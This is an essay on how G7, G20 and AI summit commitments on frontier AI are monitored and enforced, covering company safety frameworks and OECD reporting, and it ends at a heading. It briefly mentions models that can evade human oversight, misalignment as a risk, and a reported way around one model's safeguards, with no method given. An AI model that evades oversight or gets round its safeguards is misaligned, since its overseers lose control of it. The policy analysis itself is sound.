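# Leader-level forums for frontier AI governance and their accountability

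## What a leader-level forum is, and what it would mean to hold one to account

A leader-level forum is a meeting, regular or occasional, in which heads of state or government take part and issue commitments. The best-known are the annual summits of the G7 and the G20. The G7 is a group of wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also attends its summits. The G20 includes other large economies such as China, India and Brazil. A meeting between two presidents also counts if it produces commitments. Since 2023, such forums have turned to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* of international meetings on AI lists seven entries for 2020 to 2022 and 21 for 2023 to June 2026.

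Leaders at these meetings usually make political commitments, which are promises between governments that are not legally binding. Governments keep many promises that no court can enforce. Judging such a commitment requires knowing what the declaration says, who will check afterwards whether it was kept, and what a government stands to lose by ignoring it.

### How a summit works

The G7 grew out of a 1975 meeting at Rambouillet, near Paris, which the participants intended as a single event. It has no founding treaty, and it still has no charter or secretariat. The presidency rotates among the members each year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, the country holding the presidency sets the agenda and arranges the logistics, while ministers and sherpas work out the policy at earlier meetings. A sherpa is the official who negotiates a summit's texts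 on a leader's behalf. Decisions usually require consensus, so a single reluctant member can keep a sentence out of the final communiqué or weaken it.

The G20 works in much the same way but has more members. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and leaders have attended since the financial crisis of 2008. Neither group can legislate, but the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* says that G7 decisions have considerable political effect because other countries and international organisations look to the decisions of such large economies.

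Political scientists call bodies of this kind informal intergovernmental organisations. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines one as an association of three or more states that meets repeatedly at a high level, on the basis of explicitly shared expectations, but without a treaty or a secretariat. "High level" means that the people present have authority to make political commitments for their states. A formal organisation, such as the United Nations, is based on a treaty and has permanent staff who work between meetings. Both are ideal types, and many real bodies fall somewhere between them.

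The definition is narrower than "leader-level forum". It excludes a meeting between two presidents, because two states are too few. It probably also excludes the AI summits, where each host invites its own guests. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011), an earlier draft on the same subject, puts conference series in a separate category because those who attend are guests, not members. The United Nations is excluded because it is too formal. Still, the G7 and G20 fit the definition well, and Vabulas and Snidal's explanation for why informal bodies are popular also applies to the rest.

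States give up less autonomy in an informal body than in a formal one. They can change course when circumstances change, control what outsiders learn, and negotiate with less time and effort. Vabulas and Snidal found 149 such bodies created since 1815, and 32 per cent of them dealt mainly with security, against 4 per cent of formal organisations. They attribute this partly to secrecy, since informal groups typically need not record votes or leave a paper trail, so members can speak frankly. Abbott and Biersteker (2024) point out in *Soft Pooling* that states in these groups make decisions together without creating legal obligations or handing authority to an outside body.

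Summits let governments adjust their commitments and talk without a record. This is convenient for them, but it also lets them abandon promises and makes it hard for anyone to check later what was discussed. Governments choose this form partly because it holds them only weakly to account, so better drafting alone would not fix the problem.

### Why take a subject to leaders at all

One reason to involve leaders is that they can make deals that span several ministries. An official from a science ministry who wants another country to accept safety tests on its AI models cannot offer looser export controls on chips in return, because a different ministry issues the licences. A president can negotiate both. Vabulas and Snidal note that senior representatives have political room to set policy, while lower-level ones are more closely bound by instructions from their capitals. In the 2011 draft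 they also suggested that face-to-face meetings without rigid procedures may widen the range of possible bargains, and that meeting repeatedly builds familiarity that helps in a later crisis.

A leader can then go home and direct the government to act, which a negotiator cannot. Leaders can also steer formal organisations that do have staff and money, as the G20 has done with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A summit also sets a deadline, so officials who might otherwise discuss a text for years have to finish it, or at least finish something, by the day the leaders meet.

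Leader-level forums also have some fairly serious drawbacks. Leaders have little time and must divide it between AI and other issues such as wars, trade and debt. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, notes that a G20 host often coordinates more than 60 ministerial and working-group meetings in a year. The next host has wide discretion over the agenda and may have entirely different priorities.

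Informal agreements can be precise, but Vabulas and Snidal observed that they are often vague. The consensus rule helps to explain why, since a reluctant government will most readily accept wording it can already claim to satisfy. A promise to "promote" safe AI, for example, requires no immediate change, and nobody can show later that a signatory broke it.

A change of government in one member country can also make a forum lose most of its use, even if no member renounces anything. Germany, France and Poland set up the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help with political reconciliation, and ten years later they were using it to support Poland's accession to the European Union. The relationship cooled after Poland's 2015 election brought the national-conservative Law and Justice party to power. Three years later, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, was trying to revive it.

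Informal bodies last surprisingly well. Of the 149 that Vabulas and Snidal catalogued, 130 still existed in some form in 2017, including 36 that had since acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both. Only 13 per cent had ended without being replaced, against 34 per cent of formal organisations, though the informal ones are generally younger and have had less time to fail. These figures measure only whether groups continue to meet, and a group can meet every year for decades while quietly dropping most of what it promised at any one meeting.

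### What accountability requires

Accountability is an arrangement in which an actor must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The standard account comes from Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), who was writing about the European Union and wanted to rescue the word from its use as a synonym for good government. He describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", by which he means whoever receives the explanation: a parliament, a court, an auditor, even a journalist. (His forum is thus the audience, whereas in a leader-level forum the leaders are the ones making promises.)

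In the first stage of the relationship, the actor must inform the forum about what it did and, especially after a failure, justify it. The forum must then be able to ask questions and challenge the answers. Finally, it may pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A government that publishes a progress report on its summit pledges has completed only the first stage, and not even that if it was free to leave out whatever it liked. Bovens therefore does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability. Published information helps a forum, but publication alone does not oblige anyone to examine the information or give them the power to act on it.

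Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences or only questions and judgement. Bovens includes consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody imposes, separates being called to account from volunteering information. He counts informal consequences such as bad publicity, and he allows the consequences to come from a body other than the one asking the questions, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

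This is a fairly weak test for heads of government. If informal duties and consequences are enough, an uncomfortable press conference at the close of a summit might qualify. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) sets a stricter test, in which the parties must generally recognise both the standard and the judge's right to apply it. By this test, a strong state that threatens a weaker one into changing policy has constrained it without holding it to account. Hard bargaining does not count either if neither side had accepted an obligation beforehand. The stricter test is more useful here because rival governments constantly put pressure on each other, and little of that pressure concerns promises made at summits.

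Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. Three of them depend on a superior, a supervising organisation or a funder, which the leaders of large, rich states don't have. Poorer states sometimes do, as when they accept IMF supervision in exchange for support. The other four mechanisms can all apply to a promise made at a summit.

- **Peer accountability** works through the judgement of equals, who can withdraw cooperation. In 2014 the other members of what was then the G8 suspended Russia after it annexed Crimea. That was a real cost, but the offence was the seizure of territory. Failure to carry out a communiqué has never had a comparable result.
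- **Legal accountability** needs a court or something close to one. In November 2008 the G20 leaders pledged to raise no new trade barriers for a year. No tribunal could hear a complaint about the pledge, though a government could go to the World Trade Organization (WTO) if a new tariff also broke WTO rules. Grant and Keohane treated the WTO as a rare case of powerful states accepting such judgement. It has become weaker since they wrote: its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, for want of members.
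- **Market accountability** is in the hands of customers and investors. Technology companies made pledges on risk management at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and a company that broke its pledge could lose business. Grant and Keohane expected this to work best against firms with consumer brands. They expected little from shareholders, who have small reason to object to conduct that profits the firm at the expense of outsiders.
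- **Reputational accountability** relies on wide publicity. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, rates whether each member carried out selected summit commitments, with a compliance score of +1, 0 or −1. A government with a row of minus ones may lose some standing, and it loses nothing else.

### Who answers to whom

Discussions of AI summits often conflate very different accountability relationships. One is leaders' accountability to one another. Grant and Keohane find that only peer and reputational accountability apply with any consistency between powerful states. In their main example, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States in 2003 by denying the legitimacy of its attack on Iraq, but the United States went ahead. A state with large resources and a public that does not mind foreign criticism may be almost immune to such pressure. This matters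 for frontier AI because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, the two states that other governments are least able to punish.

Leaders also answer to parliaments and publics at home, and can lose office as a result. Bovens notes that members of parliament question ministers about their conduct in European councils, and that an active Danish committee can make ministers defend their position before they travel. Any parliament that took an interest could question leaders about AI commitments in a similar way. But domestic accountability serves people at home, and voters may not care about a promise made to foreigners, or may reward a leader for breaking it. Grant and Keohane warn that the arrangements that make governments responsive to citizens can work against everyone else. Domestic accountability is also much weaker where a government faces no competitive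 elections.

Bovens's "problem of many hands" makes it even harder to hold a forum to account. He writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" in large organisations, and the phrase fits summit diplomacy well. A sherpa drafts a commitment, a leader announces it, a ministry is supposed to carry it out, and a different party may be in power by the time somebody asks about the result.

A company is subject to the laws and regulators of the states where it operates, so a government can hold it to account if it has passed a law to that effect. A pledge made in front of twenty leaders does not give those leaders any such power, and most of them could not compel the company to hand over a document. Grant and Keohane find that, beyond national law, companies answer only to markets and to their reputation. A company might therefore fully honour its pledge while the governments at the same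 summit do nothing about theirs, or the reverse, and a single verdict on "the summit" would hide the difference.

### Five questions

These distinctions yield five questions to ask of any promise that leaders make, whether it concerns AI models, warheads or money laundering.

1. **Is the promise specific?** It should be possible to describe conduct that would break it. A date, a number or a named responsible body helps.
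2. **Who monitors it?** Monitoring means collecting information on whether the parties carry out their commitments. The parties may do this themselves or outsiders may do it, and self-reporting is the cheapest and least trustworthy version.
3. **Can anyone verify it?** Verification means establishing, by evidence independent of a party's own word, whether it has kept a commitment. A questionnaire that governments fill in about themselves is monitoring. An inspector with a right of entry can verify.
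4. **What does a breach cost?** Enforcement means imposing costs on a party that has broken a commitment, or withholding benefits from it. Embarrassment is a cost, but one should ask how much of it a government has already shown it can bear.
5. **Does the arrangement survive a change of leader?** A law, a budget line or a permanent staff can outlast the person who agreed to it. A friendship between two presidents cannot, and for a young arrangement the honest answer may have to wait for the next election.

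## The AI summit series and the pledges companies made there

The G7 and the G20 took up AI after decades of other work, whereas the AI summits began in 2023 with a single subject, the safety of the most capable models, which later hosts widened. The four summits so far were held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027, according to *Building Momentum*, a post by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society. Governments have announced hosts through 2028 (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2026). The series has no charter, fixed membership or permanent staff. Each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, which largely explains why promises made at one summit were so easily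 dropped at the next.

### Bletchley and Seoul

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park, including heads of government, ministers, company executives and academics. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies to address them, which could differ by country. Every government present agreed to the declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later. This wide support is unsurprising, since a government could pass no law and run no tests and still say it was studying the problem, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would break the declaration.

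On the second day, a smaller group made firmer commitments. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, without China, met the main Western developers to discuss testing models before release. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) sets out the governments' plans to build their own testing capacity and to share results, where they safely could, with other countries where a model would be in use. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023), and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to carry out tests. A company could clearly break this promise, but it had no deadline, so a company that had not yet complied could claim to be merely slow. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four large developers that had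 agreed to give the institute early access had yet to do so.

Some participants at Bletchley suggested going further by turning voluntary commitments into law, presuming a model dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise, and letting governments test models still in training. The participants agreed to return to such ideas at the next summits. The texts that governments adopted in Seoul included none of these three proposals, though the companies' pledges there went some way towards making developers show that a model is safe.

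*The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the Seoul meeting as a "mini summit" with lower attendance. The South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the leaders' session by video (The Korea Herald, *AI Seoul Summit adopts declaration on safe, innovative, inclusive AI*). The ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley adopted *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). They named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety and backed the G7's code of conduct for developers. In an annex, they said they aimed to form an international network for AI safety science, with bodies such as the new safety institutes at its centre.

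On the following day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They were already concerned about models that give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and models that can evade human oversight. China sent a delegation and joined the discussion, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it is not among the signatories. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also absent from the list.

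Governments at the Seoul summit reviewed the earlier Bletchley summit only lightly. Ministers praised the work it had started and noted the interim edition of a scientific report it had commissioned. The governments did not report in any of their three texts whether companies had opened their models to testing.

### Paris and New Delhi

France, with India as co-chair, made its summit much bigger and broader. Before the summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reported that about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people, from heads of state to artists, were invited. Safety became part of a "Trust" track, alongside tracks on topics such as the future of work and culture. The closing statement concerned "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the statement, with a note that it covers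 only civil uses, as at the earlier summits.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. Business Standard counted 58 countries that signed, plus the EU and the African Union, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61. Britain had started the summit series 15 months earlier, and the United States is home to most of the leading developers. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the Americans had demanded a statement without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The word "sustainable" in the statement's title suggests that the French did not accept all of these demands.

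The Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presents the text as building on Bletchley and Seoul. RUSI's account is much harsher, reporting that a leaked draft made only a cursory allusion to Bletchley's aims and contained no firm commitments. If that is right, the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by this date had no visible effect on what leaders were asked to sign. The organisers also relegated discussion of the new scientific report on AI safety to a back room.

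A year later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted other leaders and the heads of the largest AI companies in New Delhi, at the first summit in the series held in a developing country. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described an event that was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, with hundreds of thousands of visitors over six days. China was nearly absent, perhaps partly because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

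The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, AI for science, and "secure and trusted AI", according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the contents as voluntary principles. The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India announced 88 endorsements, 86 from countries and two from international organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the total at 91. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration.

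That is a much better list of names than Paris got, but getting it took a very undemanding text. On the Friday of the summit, the White House official Michael Kratsios told delegates that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday with American support. The US government evidently saw no contradiction, and there may not have been one, because a government can endorse voluntary principles without accepting that anyone else may judge how it follows them.

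In Delhi, companies made new voluntary commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and improving how models work in under-represented languages. Both aims are worthwhile, but they have little to do with what companies had promised in Seoul, including one promise that had fallen due a year earlier. Perrigo noted that the official text did not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on risk. After Delhi, the non-profit Partnership on AI offered to track the commitments from all four summits and establish where each stands, a job governments could have assigned when the series began more than two years earlier.

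### What companies promised in Seoul

The most precise promises in the series came from companies. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more, Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The text, which the AGORA archive of policy documents reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out roughly the following procedure.

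1. The company assesses the severe risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives examples, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.
3. It describes the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need in order to run a copy.
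4. It decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no measure brings the risk down far enough, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. That part is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one.

The rest depends heavily on the company's own judgement. It sets the thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate", and decides whether its model has crossed them. It can withhold information that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. It must explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that outsiders take no part. There is no provision for what happens if a company fails to do any of this.

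Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's conditions for accountability, among other tests, to six arrangements for governing AI. He judged frontier developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design of the six, but included them because they are the mechanism that operates for the most capable systems. He rated the American regulator of AI medical devices as strong on accountability because it can recall a product or withdraw permission to sell it. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings.

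### Who published a framework

A civil society tracker appeared soon after the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. It found that six companies had fully met the Seoul commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks as of December 2025. The eight that had not included all three Chinese firms. The EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, an online compilation that deserves some caution, names six companies without a framework: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu. Adding the other two Chinese firms, MiniMax and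 01.ai, gives eight. The compilation lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as having published frameworks, which by elimination leaves Magic AI as the twelfth.

If these lists are right, ten of the original sixteen signatories had a framework by the deadline or soon after, and only the same ten had one in December, ten months later. The other six seem to have faced no consequences, and no one officially raised the matter at the Delhi summit.

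Companies can also change the frameworks they publish. In February 2026, the month of the Delhi summit, Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that a firm that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. The change looks like a retreat from the most important clause of the Seoul text. But Anthropic could argue that it kept to the letter of that text, which let signatories change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, as Anthropic did. A commitment that a company can revise this way does little to constrain it, particularly when competition makes the commitment hard to keep.

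Legislators have since written part of the pledge into law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Zhang and colleagues argue that the voluntary frameworks informed both laws, as well as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. If so, the Seoul pledge may have mattered more for its influence on legislation than as a commitment to leaders.

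### Pledges to the White House

The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises examines pledges made to the US government. The Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. No summit adopted these commitments, but they overlap with the Seoul text on matters such as outside testing and protecting model weights.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched only the companies' own disclosures up to the end of 2024 for evidence that each of the 16 companies had satisfied each indicator. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and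 11 of them scored zero.

The researchers gave a company zero on an indicator if they found no adequate public evidence, so the study measures disclosure more directly than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the firms with a zero for weight security, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are not mainly known for building frontier models, and Wang and colleagues thought that some commitments were a poor fit for some signatories. A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, since a company might have done the same without it.

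More than a year after most of the companies had signed, nobody outside them could say with confidence whether they had kept their pledges. The White House had not set up a way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, tailored to each kind of company, with a public report after, say, six months.

The Trump administration obtained a new voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The president also said he would name someone to oversee it.

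On paper, this improves on both earlier sets of pledges. An auditor might verify what a company claims, and a board committee gives particular people a duty to ask questions. How much this helps depends largely on who chooses the auditor and who can read the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company would not face a court or a fine just for ignoring its auditor. Like the 2023 pledges, it is also an agreement between one government and companies it can already regulate, so it gives other countries no right to ask about its progress.

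### Whether a permanent organisation would help

A group convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has produced the best-developed plan for repairing the summit series. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) set out the original proposals just before the Paris summit, and Velasco and colleagues renewed the case in July 2026. They argue that the series has grown in scale and reach, but that its reliance on informal structures, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat still limits its effect on policy.

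One proposal would keep a small team in place from one summit to the next, with each host adding its own staff, to preserve some institutional memory without creating a large bureaucracy. The previous, current and next hosts would work together on a plan covering several years, so that a new host could not drop the subject. Officials would also meet between summits, partly to track progress on earlier commitments.

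The plan would split participation into two tracks. Countries with advanced AI industries, or with authority over the leading developers, would form a core group to handle governance of the most capable systems, joined by the leading companies, perhaps as observers. A wider set of countries would discuss the benefits of AI and its use in the public interest, and the host would set that part of the agenda. This would let a host such as India pursue development without dropping safety from the summit.

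One objection is that the core group would be unfair to countries outside it, which would still bear the risks of its decisions. Companies would also take part in discussions about themselves, although the 2025 memo leaves the core group's agenda to the countries. Two of the memo's authors worked for Google DeepMind, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The memo defends including companies on the grounds that talks about advanced AI are of little use without the people who build it.

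The harder problem is that the core group would need the United States. A secretariat can remind a government of its promises but can't make it want the reminders, and Kratsios's remarks in Delhi leave little doubt that Washington doesn't want them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser degree China, that nothing forces a global conversation. Other countries have little leverage. On this account, the series is weak because of who holds power over the technology, and better organisation would change fairly little.

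Defenders of the series can answer that it achieved a good deal without such leverage. Its clearest product is the International AI Safety Report. The governments at Bletchley backed the idea, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, with advice from experts representing the participating countries. An interim edition appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report published* (2026), by the British law firm Wiggin, records a second full edition in 2026. The report has therefore continued through a change of government in Britain, three changes of host and a sharp change in the summits' subject. It gives governments a common account of what models can do and how they might go wrong, but does not oblige them to act on it, as its treatment in Paris showed.

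The safety institutes are the other main achievement. Velasco and colleagues credit the early summits with the creation of institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, and the Seoul leaders' annex gave them a reason to work as a network. Unlike the declarations, the institutes have staff who keep working between summits. But they answer to the governments that fund them, and Britain's early trouble over access to models shows how much they can depend on companies' goodwill.

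The memo also credits the summits with making companies act, because promises made in Seoul were due by the Paris summit. This is partly right, but in September 2023, before any summit, Anthropic had already published the first safety framework of the kind promised in Seoul, and seven developers published safety policies a few days before Bletchley. The summits probably led some other companies to act sooner. Nobody in Paris, however, went through the list of companies in front of the leaders and executives and asked for the missing frameworks. The host could have done this without a treaty or a global regulator, but it would have had to be willing to embarrass its guests.

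## The G7, from the Hiroshima Process to Évian

The G7 took up frontier AI some months before the first AI summit. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, its members began the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks on advanced models, especially generative AI. According to *The Gender Code* (2025), the process has four parts: an analysis of risks and opportunities, guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems, and joint projects on tools and good practice. The code of conduct applies most directly to frontier developers, and leaders at the 2024 Seoul summit endorsed it.

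The G7 issued the code in October 2023. It lists 11 actions, such as reducing risks, reporting incidents, protecting personal data and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, and *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) notes that companies had not signed up to it as they had to national commitments. A developer that ignored the code therefore broke no promise of its own. In Seoul, sixteen companies at least put their names to a text, so outsiders could later tell which of them had missed the deadline.

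### Who reports, and who reads the answers

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether developers adopted the code. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with a permanent staff, which the G7 lacks. The OECD launched a reporting scheme in February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

Developers answer a questionnaire built around the code's 11 actions. The first version covered areas such as risk identification, information security, governance and safety research (CADE, *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*). The OECD publishes the answers in full and invites organisations to update them every year. In May 2026 it launched a simpler second version, with different questions for model developers and for firms that only use a model (OECD, 2026). The new version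 also takes account of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The scheme has attracted several of the most important developers, along with many organisations with little connection to frontier AI. By 30 November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports, 35 of them from 2026. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a preparatory school in South Korea had each reported twice. None of the reports came from China. Because the OECD designed the second version partly to bring in small firms, a rising total is weak evidence about the companies whose models worry governments most.

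At the launch of the second version, the OECD named 55 organisations that had pledged to complete it. Six months later, about 20 of them had a new report on the list, but Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, did not. The organisations without a new report are not strictly late, because the OECD only encouraged reports by 1 September and accepts them at any time.

The OECD does not check the reports before publishing them, and it warns that being listed does not certify compliance with the code. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Each company supplies the evidence about itself and decides what to leave out.

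Brookings, a Washington research institute, expects AI companies to use the reports to learn how their rivals manage risk, business customers to compare products, and researchers and eventually policymakers to set benchmarks. OECD staff also analyse the answers. They published a study of the first 25 reports and planned another using those that arrived by 1 September. None of these readers can send a report back with questions that the company must answer, although dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere if they read the reports.

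Saeri and colleagues give some reason to doubt that companies will voluntarily write about the most serious dangers. They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment (roughly, a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend). The sample omitted several leading developers because they are not publicly listed, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Still, the researchers sensibly recommend asking every company which risks it faces and how it addresses each one.

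The history of corporate climate reporting offers an argument for the Hiroshima framework. Companies first reported voluntarily and in inconsistent formats. A common format followed in 2017, and some places later made reporting compulsory. When Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. The Hiroshima questionnaire could be an early step on a similar path. But the British reduction followed a legal requirement, and the G7 has not proposed one for AI.

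### Kananaskis and the turn to adoption

When Canada hosted the G7 at Kananaskis in June 2025, the leaders' main concern was that people and firms were adopting AI too slowly. They promised to speed up its use in the public sector and help small and medium-sized firms adopt it. They also planned work on meeting AI's energy demand and widening access for developing countries. The word "risks" appears once in their statement, referring to developing countries' worries about disruption and exclusion.

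The Hiroshima Process remained a small part of this programme. Its code was for developers of the most capable models, but in their text the leaders treated it partly as a marketing aid. They wanted to use the results of the process to build consumers' trust, so that small firms would adopt AI more readily, and they promised to raise awareness of the OECD's questionnaire.

Some of the Kananaskis promises were specific. Leaders told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025, and said they intended to produce a "blueprint" for AI adoption by small firms. The G7 digital ministers referred to both documents as existing work when they met in Paris in May 2026. The G7 can evidently produce a document when its leaders ask for a specific one, though carrying out a plan is much harder than writing it.

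In the same declaration, the ministers also recognised that malicious actors might use AI in cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They praised the revised OECD framework and planned discussions on making different risk assessments easier to compare. Two weeks later, a decision by the American government changed the subject of the leaders' summit.

### The letter to Anthropic

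On 12 June 2026, three days before the G7 leaders met in Évian, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos can find and exploit weaknesses in software at great speed, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for public use. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

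The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other publicly available models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

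The legal instrument was a letter from the Commerce Department, which a US official confirmed, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter applied to two models from one developer. It imposed what export lawyers call an "is informed" requirement, in which the department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Kirton (2026), who leads the G7 Research Group, mistakenly wrote in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that President Trump had signed an executive order barring other G7 members from America's latest models.

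Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the department's authority to do this is doubtful. One rule the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Inside the United States, the rules restrict the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its code or weights. Commerce might answer that a rival could copy much of the model by collecting enough replies, but the department has previously said that potential access alone is not a release. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

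The difference between a presidential order and a letter from one department matters to allies. They had just lost access to two models through a procedure that required no public notice, no vote and, according to Kessler, no consultation even within the American government.

### Lunch at Évian

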